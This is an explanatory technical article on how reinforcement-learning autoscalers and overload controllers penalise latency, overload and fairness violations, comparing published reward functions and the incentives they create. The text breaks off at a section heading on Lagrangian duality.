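# Penalties for latency, overload and fairness violations during reinforcement learning exploration

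## Service limits and learning by trial and error

An autoscaler is a program that decides how many servers a web service runs. It tries to run enough to keep users from waiting without wasting money on extra ones. Suppose 180 requests arrive every second at a service whose servers each handle about 100 requests a second. Under standard queueing formulas (random arrivals, randomly varying service times, one shared queue), the average response time with two servers is about 53 milliseconds, but one request in a hundred takes longer than 233 milliseconds. With three servers, one in a hundred takes longer than about 54 milliseconds. If the operator wants 99% of requests to finish within 100 milliseconds, the service needs three servers, even though the average with two is well under that limit.

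If real traffic matched the formulas, an engineer could calculate how many servers a service needs. An autoscaler that starts with no model of the service has to learn this from experience, for example by running only two servers and recording the response times while real users get slow answers. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that improves decisions in this way, by trying actions and scoring the results with a number called the reward. Engineers usually build a limit into such a system by subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the system breaks the limit. However, the system may break the limit many times before the penalties change its behaviour, and it may learn something from the penalty other than what the operator wanted.

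Most autoscalers in use today do not learn by trial and error. *ScaleBench* (2026) describes how Kubernetes, the most widely deployed software for running services across many machines, commonly relies on an autoscaler that reacts to processor load. With a 70% load target, the autoscaler multiplies the current number of servers by the measured load percentage, divides by 70 and rounds up (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?*). In the example above, two servers run at 90% load, so the rule gives 2.57, which rounds up to three. Three servers run at 60% load, which again gives 2.57, so the number stays at three. An autoscaler that starts with three servers in this example therefore never tries two.

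The case for learning is that such rules react only after load has crossed a threshold, which somebody has to tune for each application, as *VERA* (2026) points out. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration*, add that a fixed rule optimises one step at a time, while a learned one can act before demand arrives. But they also report that after a decade of research, learned controllers have had no noticeable impact in production.

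### States, actions and delayed consequences

Zhang and colleagues built a simulated Kubernetes autoscaler in which a learning controller adds and removes servers. Every 15 seconds the controller receives a *state*, a list of six numbers: processor load, memory use, request rate, a high percentile of response time, error rate and the current number of servers (between one and ten). It then picks an *action*: remove two servers, remove one, do nothing, add one or add two. The simulator returns a reward, which is lower when more servers run and is further reduced when the service misses its targets. The *policy* is the rule that maps states to actions, and training changes the policy to increase total reward.

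The simplest version of trial-and-error learning is the *bandit* problem, in which the learner faces the same options repeatedly and each choice affects only the immediate reward. In a contextual bandit, the learner also observes a state, but its action doesn't influence the next one. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the standard textbook by Sutton and Barto, defines the full reinforcement learning problem as one in which actions also influence later states and, through them, later rewards.

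Server management belongs in the second category. *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of Google's handbook on running reliable services, describes a service that is healthy at 10,000 requests a second and starts crashing at 11,000. Cutting the traffic to 9,000 will almost certainly not stop the crashes, because by then only a small fraction of the servers still work and they receive all the traffic. If 10% are healthy, the load has to fall to about 1,000 before the service recovers. Whether the service can handle 9,000 requests a second therefore depends on what happened a few minutes earlier. A bandit method cannot represent this because it treats every round as a fresh start.

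Reinforcement learning usually weights later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The learner maximises the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on. Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* explains that γ = 0 makes the learner care only about the immediate reward, while values near 1 make it far-sighted. Discounting also weakens penalties that arrive late. For example, removing a server saves money at once, but the queue it causes may take two minutes to build up, which is eight steps of 15 seconds. With γ = 0.99, a penalty eight steps away keeps 92% of its weight. With γ = 0.5 it keeps only 0.4%, so even a severe penalty can have almost no effect.

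### Exploration

A learner that always takes the action with the best record so far may never find a better one, so learning algorithms use *exploration*, which means deliberately trying actions whose results are uncertain.

One way to explore is to pick a random action some fraction of the time. Suppose an autoscaler with the five actions above, two of which remove servers, chooses at random in one step out of ten. At 240 decisions an hour, it makes 24 random choices, and on average about ten of them remove servers solely to explore.

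Algorithms that output a continuous number usually explore by adding random noise to it. Zhang and colleagues convert such outputs, which range from −1 to 1, into a whole number of servers to add or remove by dividing the range at −0.6, −0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. An output of 0 leaves the number of servers unchanged, but adding noise of −0.25 removes a server.

The *entropy bonus* adds a multiple of the policy's entropy to the training objective, which keeps the policy from settling on one action too early. Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads probability across the actions. It is zero if one action is certain and about 1.61 (the natural logarithm of 5) if all five are equally likely. A policy that correctly rules out a harmful action therefore loses some of the bonus.

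None of these methods, in its basic form, distinguishes a harmless trial from one that breaks a limit. How much that matters depends on the task. Khilji and colleagues compare tasks by how long an action's effect takes to appear and how easily the operator can undo it. A bad routing decision shows its effect within seconds and is easy to reverse. Adding or removing servers takes seconds to minutes to show an effect and is only partly reversible. Moving a service between machines can take hours to show its effect and is hard to undo.

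### Latency, overload and fairness

A *service-level objective* (SLO) is a measurable target for a service. Google's *Service Level Objectives* gives the example that 99% of calls, averaged over one minute and measured across all the servers, finish in less than 100 milliseconds. This target limits the *p99 latency*, the response time that 99% of requests in a measuring window do not exceed. Google recommends percentiles over averages because an average can stay flat while the slowest requests get much slower. In the two-server case at the start of this section, the average of 53 milliseconds would meet a 100-millisecond target, but the p99 of 233 milliseconds would not.

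The definition of a service limit includes a measuring window, and both short and long windows cause problems for a learner. In the steadiest of Zhang and colleagues' workloads, about 100 requests arrive per minute, or 25 per decision. The 99th percentile latency over a single decision is therefore just the slowest request, and a penalty based on it would depend heavily on luck. (Their simulator reports the 95th percentile, which is the second slowest of 25.) A longer window gives a steadier number, but it mixes the effects of several decisions and hides short bursts. In Google's example, a system that receives 200 requests in every even-numbered second and none in the odd ones has the same one-minute average as a system that receives a steady 100 per second.

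Google advises operators to set an *error budget*, the rate at which a service may miss its SLO, and to track it daily or weekly. For example, a budget of 1% of minutes allows the service to miss its SLO for about 100 minutes a week.

A service is in *overload* when requests arrive faster than its servers can finish them. In an example from Google's *Handling Overload*, a datacentre with 100 server processes that each handle 500 requests a second should receive no more than 50,000 requests a second. A service can miss its latency target without being overloaded. Two servers that together finish 200 requests a second are not overloaded by 180 arrivals a second, even though their p99 latency is bad. At 210 arrivals a second, the queue grows by ten requests every second. After one minute, 600 requests are waiting, and a new one waits about three seconds.

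Real queues have a maximum length, and a server usually rejects new requests once its queue is full. In Google's example, the queue holds ten requests for every worker thread and each request takes 100 milliseconds to process, so the last request in a full queue takes 1.1 seconds, including one second of waiting. Rejected requests may have no response time, so a penalty on the latency of completed requests can miss the worst of an overload. Zhang and colleagues guard against this by also counting a violation whenever the error rate exceeds 5%.

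Fairness between users needs a number too. The usual one comes from Jain, Chiu and Hawe (1984), in *A Quantitative Measure of Fairness and Discrimination for Resource Allocation*. If n users receive amounts x₁ to xₙ, then *Jain's index* is

$$J = \frac{(x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_n)^2}{n\,(x_1^2 + x_2^2 + \dots + x_n^2)}$$

For two users with shares of 3 and 1, the numerator is 4² = 16, the denominator is 2 × (9 + 1) = 20, and the index is 0.8. If k of the n users split everything equally and the rest get nothing, the index is k/n, so it is 1 when all users have equal shares and 1/n when one user has everything. Researchers still use the index to evaluate load balancing and congestion control, according to *Specification, Application, and Operationalization of a Metamodel of Fairness* (2025).

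Three properties of the index matter when it is part of a reward. It ignores scale, so shares of 0.3 and 0.1 also score 0.8, and a system that serves everyone equally badly scores a perfect 1. It also falls very little when one user in a large group is starved. With 100 users, 99 of them served equally and one given nothing, it is 0.99. Finally, it depends on what the operator chooses to equalise. In a simple network model from Jain and colleagues, each user may have a set number of unacknowledged packets in transit. If one user is allowed 3 and the other 1, the index is 0.8 for their throughputs but 1 for their response times, which are identical. Where one user has paid for more, Jain and colleagues propose dividing each user's share by that user's entitlement before computing the index.

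### A limit as a constraint and a limit as a price

There are two basic ways to put any of these limits into a learning problem. The first is the *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP), which keeps the reward and the violations in separate accounts. Let c be a cost that equals 1 in a step where the service breaks its limit and 0 otherwise. In the form that Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, give, the task is to find the policy π that solves

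$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d$$

The operator chooses the limit d. With γ = 0.99, the weights γᵗ add up to 100, so d = 1 allows violations in roughly 1% of steps, though early steps count for more. The problem has a solution only if some policy can meet the limit.

The second way is to fold the cost into the reward and maximise the expected discounted sum of r − λc. Here the operator chooses the penalty weight λ, which is a price per violation, and the number of violations is whatever comes out. Suppose a third server costs one point per step, and that running only two breaks the limit in 20% of steps. At λ = 6 the two-server policy loses 1.2 points a step in penalties, so the third server pays for itself. Now traffic eases and two servers break the limit in only 10% of steps. The expected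 penalty falls to 0.6, the third server is no longer worth its point, and the best policy under this reward breaks the limit one step in ten. Had the operator stated a cap of 1% of steps, running two servers all the time would have been ruled out in both cases. (Some methods instead adjust λ as training goes on.)

Khilji and colleagues call it a category error to make an SLO one term of a reward, where it can be traded against other terms. They argue that the system must meet the SLO. This is a little stricter than operators' own practice, since an error budget explicitly permits some misses. But an error budget limits the number of misses and doesn't allow more in exchange for gains elsewhere, so they seem to be right to treat an SLO as a constraint rather than a reward term.

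The CMDP caps only the expected number of violations, so a single run can go far over the cap. For example, ignoring discounting, one-hour runs might have 240 steps and an allowance of 24 violations each. A policy that has no violations in nine runs out of ten but breaks the limit at every step of the tenth averages exactly 24, so it satisfies the constraint. Kushwaha and colleagues also describe *instantaneous* constraints, which must hold at every step. These are much harder to learn under, and engineers often enforce them with a separate mechanism that intercepts unsafe actions.

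### Violations in training and in the final policy

Kushwaha and colleagues define the goal of safe reinforcement learning as satisfying the constraints both during and after training. Many experiments, however, measure only whether the final policy respects the limit, not how often the system broke it during training.

Zhang and colleagues use a typical protocol. They train each controller for 50,000 steps, or 8.7 days at 15 seconds a step, and then count violations only in separate one-hour runs of the trained policy. Violations during training in a simulator do not affect customers, so leaving them out is reasonable if the operator plans to train in simulation and deploy the result unchanged. On a live service, training would expose customers to more than a week of experiments.

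*Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (Zuo and He, 2025) does measure constraint violation during training, by adding up how far the policy falls short of the constraint in each episode. It keeps this sum separate from the *regret*, the reward lost by not using the best policy from the start.

The number of violations during training does not show how well the final policy will avoid them. A learner may run only two servers hundreds of times, collect hundreds of penalties, and end with a policy that never does so again. Another may never go below five servers in training, finish without a violation, and fail the first time traffic doubles because it never encountered that case. A penalty also comes after the violation, so it can make the next one less likely but cannot prevent the first by a learner that starts without prior knowledge.

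### What theory, simulation and live tests can show

Mathematical results are the only evidence that covers every system meeting their assumptions. A theorem can bound the violations in training or prove that a certain penalty weight enforces a limit. The weakness is that a real service may not meet the assumptions. Zuo and He, for example, assume a finite set of states and actions and training split into episodes of fixed length, whereas a production service has continuous measurements and never starts over.

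Simulation lets researchers run the same hour of traffic against many controllers and count every violation without hurting anyone. Khilji and colleagues, who tested only in simulators, note that public simulators leave out contention between programs on the same machine, very short bursts, scheduling jitter and the behaviour of the slowest requests. A p99 depends heavily on these effects. They argue that comparisons between two controllers on the same simulated traffic remain valid. That is true within the simulator, but it is less certain that the ranking carries over to real machines, since the missing effects could hurt one controller more than the other.

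Tests on running software include those effects. The *ScaleBench* platform, for instance, installs each autoscaler as a native component of a Kubernetes cluster. A test cluster with generated traffic still allows repeated runs, but it does not serve real users. In a production service, the operator cannot repeat the same traffic conditions with a different controller, and has good reason to stop an experiment once response times start to climb.

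## How published reward functions charge for a violation

Engineers who put a limit into the reward have to decide how to penalize a violation. They can give a response time 5% over the target the same penalty as one ten times over it, or a smaller one. They can apply the penalty every second or once a day, and they can either keep rewarding the controller for saving servers while the service is failing or withhold that reward. Published systems differ on all of these points, and the choice affects which policy scores best.

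One example is enough to compare most of the formulas. In it, a service has a p99 latency target of 100 milliseconds, and three measurements exceed that target: 105, 250 and 1,000 milliseconds.

### Charges that depend on latency

The simplest charge is flat. Fettes, Karanth and colleagues (2023), in *Reclaimer*, describe a controller that divides processor cores among *microservices*, the small separate programs that together answer a user's request. Its reward for each one-second step is

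$$r = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the p99 exceeds the target} \\ \alpha \times (\text{share of the allowed cores left unallocated}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the example, the reward is −1 all three times. Reducing the p99 from 1,000 milliseconds to 105 doesn't increase the reward, which rises only when the p99 drops below 100 milliseconds.

The number α sets the value of saved cores and so, indirectly, how many violations are worth accepting. Suppose a cautious policy saves 40% of the cores and never breaks the limit, while a bold one saves 60% but breaks it in a fraction p of the seconds. With α = 1, the cautious policy earns 0.4 per second and the bold one earns 0.6(1 − p) − p, so the bold one scores better if p is below 12.5%. This threshold rises to 28.6% with α = 10 and falls to 1.9% with α = 0.1. Fettes and colleagues tried these three values and kept α = 1 because, in tests,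 it produced controllers that avoided violations and still saved cores. The formula doesn't guarantee this result, since with α = 1 a policy that breaks the limit every tenth second can still score better than a cautious one if it saves enough cores.

In *RAPID*, Penney, Li and colleagues (2023) use a penalty that grows with latency up to a cap. Their controller manages a server on which an important user-facing program shares the hardware with background jobs. When the program's latency exceeds the target, the reward is −min(latency/target, 2.5). With a target of 100 milliseconds, the penalty is 1.05 at 105 milliseconds and 2.5 at both 250 and 1,000. They capped the penalty because, in their view, all severe violations call for the same response, throttling the background jobs as far as possible, so larger penalties would only add noise to the estimates the controller learns from. The cap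 makes sense for their problem, but less for an autoscaler, where a p99 latency of 250 milliseconds might call for one more server and a p99 of 1,000 for five.

The same controller also loses reward as latency approaches the target. Below the target, it receives a bonus for the resources it gives to background jobs, minus the amount by which latency/target exceeds 0.5. That deduction is 0.25 at 75 milliseconds and 0.5 at 100, so the penalty begins before the first violation. Under the flat penalty, a p99 latency of 99 milliseconds is treated the same as one of 20.

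Qiu, Banerjee and colleagues (2020), in *FIRM*, do not subtract a penalty at all. They pay a bonus that shrinks as latency rises. Their controller sets limits on five resources for each microservice (processor time, memory bandwidth, cache, disk bandwidth and network bandwidth), and its reward is

$$r = \alpha \cdot SM \cdot 5 + (1-\alpha)\,(U_1 + U_2 + U_3 + U_4 + U_5)$$

Here SM is the target latency divided by the current latency, and each U is a utilisation, the share of a resource's limit that the microservice is using. With a target of 100 milliseconds, SM is 0.95 at 105 milliseconds, 0.40 at 250 and 0.10 at 1,000. The definition has no upper bound, so read literally it gives a score of 2 at 50 milliseconds.

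This formula lets the controller trade latency directly against utilisation. With α = 0.5, the reward divided by five is half of SM plus half of the average utilisation. Latency at twice the target lowers SM from 1 to 0.5, and a rise of 50 percentage points in average utilisation exactly offsets this. The controller can get such a rise without doing any more useful work. For example, a microservice that uses 3 of its 10 cores has a utilisation of 30%, and cutting its limit to 3.75 cores raises that to 80%. A larger α prevents this particular trade, and above two thirds even a rise from 0 to 100% could not offset a doubling of latency.

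The shrinking bonus also gives the controller little incentive to speed up a very slow service. Cutting latency from 200 milliseconds to 100 raises SM by 0.5, but cutting it from 1,000 to 500 raises SM by only 0.1. Despite the loophole, Qiu and colleagues report that their controller had up to 16 times fewer SLO violations than the standard Kubernetes autoscaler.

Hu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *MSARS*, print another shrinking bonus. It is 1 up to the target, and beyond it

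$$e^{-\left(\frac{\text{latency} - \text{target}}{\text{target}}\right)^2}$$

This curve is almost flat just past the target, steep around 1.7 times the target and flat again far beyond that. Hu and colleagues then divide the bonus by a utilisation term, which is 1 at the preferred utilisation and grows with the cube of the distance from it. For one machine and one resource, missing the preferred utilisation by 20 percentage points lowers the reward as much as a response time 9% over the target.

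| Source | What the formula gives | 105 ms | 250 ms | 1,000 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fettes and colleagues | reward | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Penney and colleagues | reward | −1.05 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Qiu and colleagues | latency bonus (1 at the target) | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Hu and colleagues | latency bonus (1 at the target) | 0.998 | 0.105 | about 0 |

The formulas differ most in the 105-millisecond column. A latency of 105 milliseconds is a miss under an SLO, and also under the first two formulas. The two bonuses hardly change there, so training on them gives a controller little incentive to stay just under the limit rather than just over it.

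### Two thresholds, refunds and separate deadlines

Some designers use more than one limit. In *Learning to Remember*, Shaikh, Reali and Femminella (2026) present an autoscaler for serverless functions, which are short programs that a cloud platform runs on demand. They score the average latency over each minute against a target of 20 milliseconds and a hard threshold of 50. The score is 1 up to 20 milliseconds and falls linearly to 0.5 at 50. Just above 50 it drops to zero, then falls further, to a floor of −1, as latency rises.

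The paper does not state the unit of latency in its formula, and the unit determines how fast the score falls to its floor of −1. Above the threshold, the score is −0.5 × (latency − threshold)/0.1. If latency is in seconds, the score reaches −1 at 250 milliseconds. If latency is in milliseconds, like the thresholds in the text, it reaches −1 at 50.2 milliseconds, so the penalty is in practice flat rather than gradual.

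Handaoui, Dartois and colleagues (2020), in *ReLeaSER*, take their charge from the kind of contract that cloud providers offer. Their controller helps a provider sell capacity that its regular customers are not using. The provider forecasts how much those customers will need, adds a safety margin and sells the rest cheaply. A violation here has nothing to do with latency: it happens when actual use exceeds the forecast. The reward is the day's revenue minus a refund, which depends on the total duration of violations that day:

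| Minutes of violation in a day | Refund |
|---|---|
| up to 15 | none |
| over 15, up to 120 | 10% |
| over 120, up to 720 | 15% |
| over 720 | 30% |

At the price of $0.0317 an hour, one container (a packaged program with a fixed share of a machine) earns about 76 cents a day. A violation costs the provider about 8 cents when it passes 15 minutes, and nothing more until it reaches two hours. A provider in violation all day still keeps 70% of its revenue, so it would earn more by selling 150 containers with constant violations than 100 with none.

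With such a charge, nobody has to invent a penalty weight, because the reward is the provider's actual income. But the charge reflects the customer's loss only as well as the contract does. Handaoui and colleagues point out that large data-processing jobs have to restart after a violation, and the refund does not grow with the work the customer loses.

Services that run language models have two latencies to control, the time until the first token (a word or piece of a word) appears and the time until the answer is complete. In *Exploiting the Flexibility of LLM Inference for Frequency Regulation Service*, Sun and Ding (2026) penalize them separately, by λ₁ for each first-token violation and λ₂ for each end-to-end violation. An operator who thinks users mind a slow start more than a slow finish can set λ₁ higher.

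The simulated cluster of 10,000 graphics processors also varies its power use to help balance the electricity grid, partly by delaying requests. The total reward gives weight 1 to the error in following the power signal, 10⁻⁴ to the violation penalty and 5 × 10⁻⁸ to a bonus for requests completed on time. The paper gives no values for λ₁ and λ₂, so the weight of 10⁻⁴ alone doesn't determine how much a violation lowers the reward. If both were 1, 100 violations would lower the reward as much as a 1% error in power. About 20,000 requests arrive in each two-second control interval, so 100 violations would be 0.5% of them.

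When Sun and Ding required the cluster to vary its power by 10% of its rated capacity, 2.59% of requests violated their limits. At 40%, the violation rate was 7.41%, and the average wait for the first token rose from 0.94 to 5.66 seconds. Some of that increase was probably unavoidable, because using less power means delaying more work. But it is also what one would expect from a penalty, since the controller accepts more violations as the competing goal becomes more demanding. A cap on violations would have forced the controller either to hold the violation rate or to follow the power signal less accurately.

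### Rejected requests and late requests

Unlike an autoscaler, which deals with overload by adding servers, an overload controller rejects requests, so its reward function has to weigh rejecting a request against answering it late.

*Multi-Objective Adaptive Rate Limiting in Microservices Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) penalizes violations through a weighted reward. Its controller adjusts the maximum rate of requests that a service admits. The reward is 0.5 times the share of requests that succeed, plus 0.4 times a latency bonus, minus 0.1 times the relative change in the rate limit. The latency bonus is 1 while the average response time meets its target and decays exponentially as the response time rises above the target.

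Lateness can therefore lower the reward by at most 0.4, the same amount as rejecting 80% of requests. If the controller can restore normal latency by rejecting 60% of requests, it scores higher by doing so. If it would have to reject 90%, it scores higher by admitting every request and letting them all wait, provided they eventually succeed. This assumes that rejected requests count in the total. If the share covers only admitted requests, the only penalty for rejecting requests is the small one for changing the limit.

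Lyu and colleagues also list hard limits on latency, errors and resource use that the policy must satisfy, but neither of the two training objectives they publish includes a term for those limits.

*TopFull* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2024) avoids choosing weights by maximising *goodput*, the rate of successful responses that arrive within the latency target. Late responses and rejected requests both add nothing to goodput. The learned part of the system takes goodput and latency percentiles as input, and outputs the factor by which to raise or lower the admitted rate for each type of request. A separate condition requires the load on the microservices to stay within their capacity.

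Where a system measures lost throughput affects the reward. Suppose 10,000 requests per second of each of two types arrive. Both types need microservice A, which can handle 10,000 a second, and type 1 also needs microservice B, which can handle 3,000. If A admits 5,000 of each type, B discards 2,000 of the type 1 requests, and the system answers only 8,000 requests a second. If A instead admits 3,000 of type 1 and 7,000 of type 2, the system answers all 10,000. A reward based on A's throughput would score the two cases equally, while a reward based on goodput would score the second higher.

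Goodput does not measure how admitted requests are divided between types. Admitting no type 1 requests and 10,000 of type 2 also gives a goodput of 10,000, so the total provides no reason to serve type 1. An operator who wants type 1 served needs a priority rule or a separate fairness term.

### The incentive to give up

A flat penalty can make it profitable to abandon a struggling service. Suppose an autoscaler can run between one and ten servers, each server costs one point per step, and any step with a violation costs a further λ points. If v is 1 in a step with a violation and 0 otherwise, the reward for running n servers is

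$$r = -n - \lambda v$$

Now traffic jumps to a level that needs twelve servers. Every available choice violates the limit, so v is always 1. Running ten servers scores −10 − λ and running one scores −1 − λ, so the best-scoring action is to run one, although ten could have handled five sixths of the traffic. Raising the penalty does not help, because λ lowers both scores equally.

An extra server can pay for itself in the current step only by making a violation less likely, and here it cannot.

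Real violations usually end, and a learner that values future rewards has a reason to end them sooner. Fettes and colleagues cut every microservice in a hotel-booking application to half a core for ten seconds. After they restored the maximum allocation, the queues still took 15 seconds to empty.

Suppose our autoscaler has a backlog that ten servers would clear in K steps, after which three servers would be enough. If it runs one server instead, the violation never ends. With λ = 6, giving up scores −7 per step forever. Recovering scores −16 per step for K steps and −3 per step afterwards. With a discount factor γ, recovery is the better choice when

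$$\gamma^K > \frac{9}{7+\lambda} = \frac{9}{13}$$

For γ = 0.99 this holds for backlogs of up to 36 steps. For γ = 0.9 it holds only up to three, so a learner facing a 15-step backlog like the one in the hotel application would get a higher return by not clearing it. A larger penalty does help in this case, because the violation is no longer certain to last. At λ = 50 and γ = 0.9, recovery gives a higher return for backlogs of up to 17 steps.

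The simulated autoscaler of Zhang and colleagues has the same problem, because its reward falls with every extra server and falls further with missed targets. Fettes and colleagues remove most of the incentive to cut cores during a violation by leaving the penalty for using them out of the reward. Every allocation then scores −1, so the controller gains nothing immediately by cutting or adding cores, and only the prospect of later rewards favours recovery. The capped penalty of Penney and colleagues works the same way when latency exceeds 2.5 times the target. Between the target and that point, each reduction in latency immediately raises the reward.

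Qiu and colleagues still reward utilisation during a violation. If a microservice's latency stays at ten times the target whatever the controller does, the controller can increase its reward only by improving utilisation, which it can do by tightening the limits. In the reward of Shaikh and colleagues, once the latency score reaches its minimum, only the other terms can make one action worse than another. One of those terms penalises changing the number of servers, which favours doing nothing.

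Under the refund scheme, a provider that has been in violation for 12 hours pays nothing more for the rest of the day, so it should sell all the capacity it can. The controller that Handaoui and colleagues trained could hardly have detected this point, because its state contains only the past hour's forecast errors and no running total of violation time for the day. For the same reason, it could not detect when it was about to cross the 15-minute mark.

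Individual requests can have the same problem. Sun and Ding's reward gives a completion bonus only for requests that finish before their deadline. If each violation counts once, finishing a request that has already missed both limits adds no reward, so the scheduler has no incentive to finish it. Goodput also gives no incentive to finish late requests, but this can be useful during an overload, when working on them takes capacity away from requests that could still be on time.

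One remedy is to penalize the share of requests that fail instead of the violation as a whole. In the twelve-server example, suppose each server handles a twelfth of the traffic on time and the service rejects the rest. If the penalty is λ times the rejected share, each extra server reduces the penalty by λ/12 and costs 1, so ten servers are the best choice for any λ above 12.

### What else changes the effective charge

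The same penalty can be severe or negligible depending on how often the system applies it. A ten-second burst of slow responses incurs ten penalties in a system with one-second steps, but may incur none in a system that averages latency over a minute. If traffic is steady and latency averages 200 milliseconds for ten seconds and 10 milliseconds for the other fifty, the one-minute average is about 42 milliseconds, which is under the hard threshold used by Shaikh and colleagues.

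Short windows have the opposite problem. Penney and colleagues held the demand on a program constant and found that one-second p99 readings could still differ from the long-term average by more than 100%. A fixed penalty for each reading over the limit therefore tightens the limit in effect. Suppose the limit is 100 milliseconds and the long-term p99 is 80. If one reading in five exceeds 100, the service is penalized for a fifth of its readings even though it meets its target over the long run.

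Reliable latency readings may require averaging over something like 15 seconds, which is too slow for the controller, according to the paper. The reward is therefore based on measured latency only during an initial sampling phase of about 100 seconds. After that, the controller acts every 0.2 seconds, and its reward uses a prediction of long-term latency calculated from hardware counters, such as the number of instructions the processor has completed. The system keeps measuring latency, but only to improve the predictor. The predictions give fast and steady feedback, but the learner receives no penalty for a violation that the predictor misses.

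The weight of a delayed penalty depends on both the discount factor and the length of a step. Penney and colleagues use γ = 0.8 with steps of 0.2 seconds, and Qiu and colleagues use 0.9 with steps of one second. In the hotel-booking demonstration, steady violations began about three seconds after the cut in cores. A penalty delayed that long keeps 73% of its weight with Qiu and colleagues' settings and 3.5% with Penney and colleagues'. Penney and colleagues justify their low value by saying that a few further actions can generally correct a bad allocation. That seems right for processor frequency and memory bandwidth, but the same setting would be a poor choice for a controller whose mistakes cause queues to build up.

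Normalisation also changes the penalty for a violation relative to the penalty for using cores. Fettes and colleagues divide the allocated cores by the total that the operator allows. Suppose that total is 100 cores, the controller allocates 40 and α is 1. The controller receives a reward of 0.6 per second, and a violation lowers the reward by 1.6 in total, as much as allocating 160 cores for one second would. If the operator raises only the allowance, to 200, the same 40 cores give a reward of 0.8 and a violation lowers it by 1.8. Each core now lowers the reward by half as much, so the violation is equivalent to allocating 360 cores for one second.

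Penalties based on violation counts, like Sun and Ding's, depend on traffic. At a violation rate of 2%, doubling the number of requests doubles the penalty, while the penalty for a 1% error in power stays the same.

When a reward function has several weighted terms, the weights alone are a poor guide to how much each term affects the reward. Shaikh and colleagues give latency a weight of 0.55, processor efficiency 0.25, successful requests 0.12 and stability 0.08, but the terms have very different ranges. The stability term subtracts 0.5 per server for any change of more than two servers, with no upper bound, so adding ten servers in one minute lowers the reward by 0.08 × 5 = 0.4. When average latency crosses the 50-millisecond threshold, the reward drops by 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.275, although that loss recurs every minute and the penalty for adding servers does not.

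The success term also drops sharply at a threshold. It is 1 when at least 99% of requests succeed and otherwise the logarithm of the success rate. Falling from 99% to 98% lowers the reward by about 0.12, and falling from 99% to 50% lowers it by about 0.20. Failing half of all requests therefore lowers the reward less than crossing the latency threshold does, as long as requests that fail slowly are left out of the average latency.

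The efficiency term is also odd, because it carries a quarter of the nominal weight but barely penalizes extra servers. The controller chooses a target for processor load (30%, 50%, 70% or 90%), and the term gives full marks when the actual load is within 10 percentage points of that target. A controller that picks 30% and runs enough servers to stay there scores as well as one that picks 90% and uses a third as many. Shaikh and colleagues say they chose this design deliberately, to reward consistency between the target and the result.

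They chose the four weights by trial and error, then tested how much the choice mattered by changing each weight by 50% in either direction and recalculating the average reward of every controller in their comparison. Their own controller ranked first each time. It also ranked first in all 81 combinations when they varied the four weights together, with a smallest lead of 0.067. Changing the latency weight affected its score the most, moving it by 0.449, compared with 0.055 for the stability weight.

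Shaikh and colleagues ran this test by re-scoring finished runs, without retraining any controller. The test is good evidence that their controller's lead does not depend on the exact weights used to grade it. But the weights matter mainly during training, where they determine which behaviour the controller learns. A controller trained with half the latency weight might have learned to cross the 50-millisecond threshold much more often, and re-scoring the old runs could not have revealed this.

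## Theory: what a penalty can and cannot enforce

### A price instead of a limit

Suppose a service runs on several identical copies of a program, or *replicas*, and each replica costs 0.01 points per step. With two, three, four or five replicas, the service breaches its SLO in 3%, 1.5%, 0.8% or 0.4% of steps. The operator wants breaches in at most 1% of steps and tries to get this by charging λ for each one. If b is the breach rate, running n replicas costs an average of 0.01n + λb per step:

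| Replicas | Breach rate | Cost at λ = 1 | Cost at λ = 2 | Cost at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3% | 0.050 | 0.080 | 0.110 |
| 3 | 1.5% | 0.045 | 0.060 | 0.075 |
| 4 | 0.8% | 0.048 | 0.056 | 0.064 |
| 5 | 0.4% | 0.054 | 0.058 | 0.062 |

With λ = 1, running three replicas gives the highest reward, so the best policy breaches the SLO in 1.5% of steps, which exceeds the limit. More training would not help, because it would only bring the agent closer to that policy.

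A fourth replica costs 0.01 and prevents breaches in 0.7% of steps, so it is worth adding only if λ is above 0.01/0.007, or about 1.43. A fifth prevents breaches in another 0.4% of steps and is worth adding only if λ is above 2.5. Four replicas, the smallest number that meets the limit, is therefore the best choice only when λ is between about 1.43 and 2.5. An operator would need the breach rates to calculate this range, and could use them to choose four replicas directly.

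The range also depends on factors unrelated to the limit. If the deduction per replica doubles to 0.02 points, the range becomes 2.86 to 5, and a weight of 2 results in three replicas instead of four.

Sometimes no penalty weight selects the cheapest option that meets the limit. Suppose another service can run two, four or five replicas, with breach rates of 4%, 3% and 0.2%, and the limit is 3%. Breach rates could look like this if most breaches come from a regular burst of traffic that five replicas can absorb and four cannot. Four replicas would be the cheapest option within the limit, but they score better than two only if λ is above 2, and better than five only if λ is below 0.36. No weight meets both conditions, so two replicas score best when λ is below about 0.79, and five score best when it is above.

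Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) explain the general rule in *Position*. If one plots the cost of each option against its violations, a fixed weight can select only points on the convex envelope, the curve that a string would follow if pulled tight underneath the points. The point for four replicas lies above the straight line between the points for two and five, so no fixed weight can select it. Their example is to minimise cos x subject to sin x ≤ 0.5, for x between 0 and π/2. The answer is x = π/6. If the weight is below 1, the penalised minimum is at π/2, where sin x is twice the limit. If the weight is above 1, the minimum is at 0, where sin x is zero and cos x is larger than necessary.

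A controller can also switch between two choices, which this example doesn't allow. If it runs five replicas 26% of the time and two replicas the other 74%, the average breach rate is 3% and the average number of replicas is about 2.8. Running four all the time gives the same average breach rate but costs much more. However, replicas take time to start and queues take time to build up, so the controller has to stay with each choice for a while. It could even run two replicas for the first 22 days of a month and five for the last eight. The month would meet the 3% limit, but users would have had a 4% breach rate for three weeks.

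### Lagrangian duality

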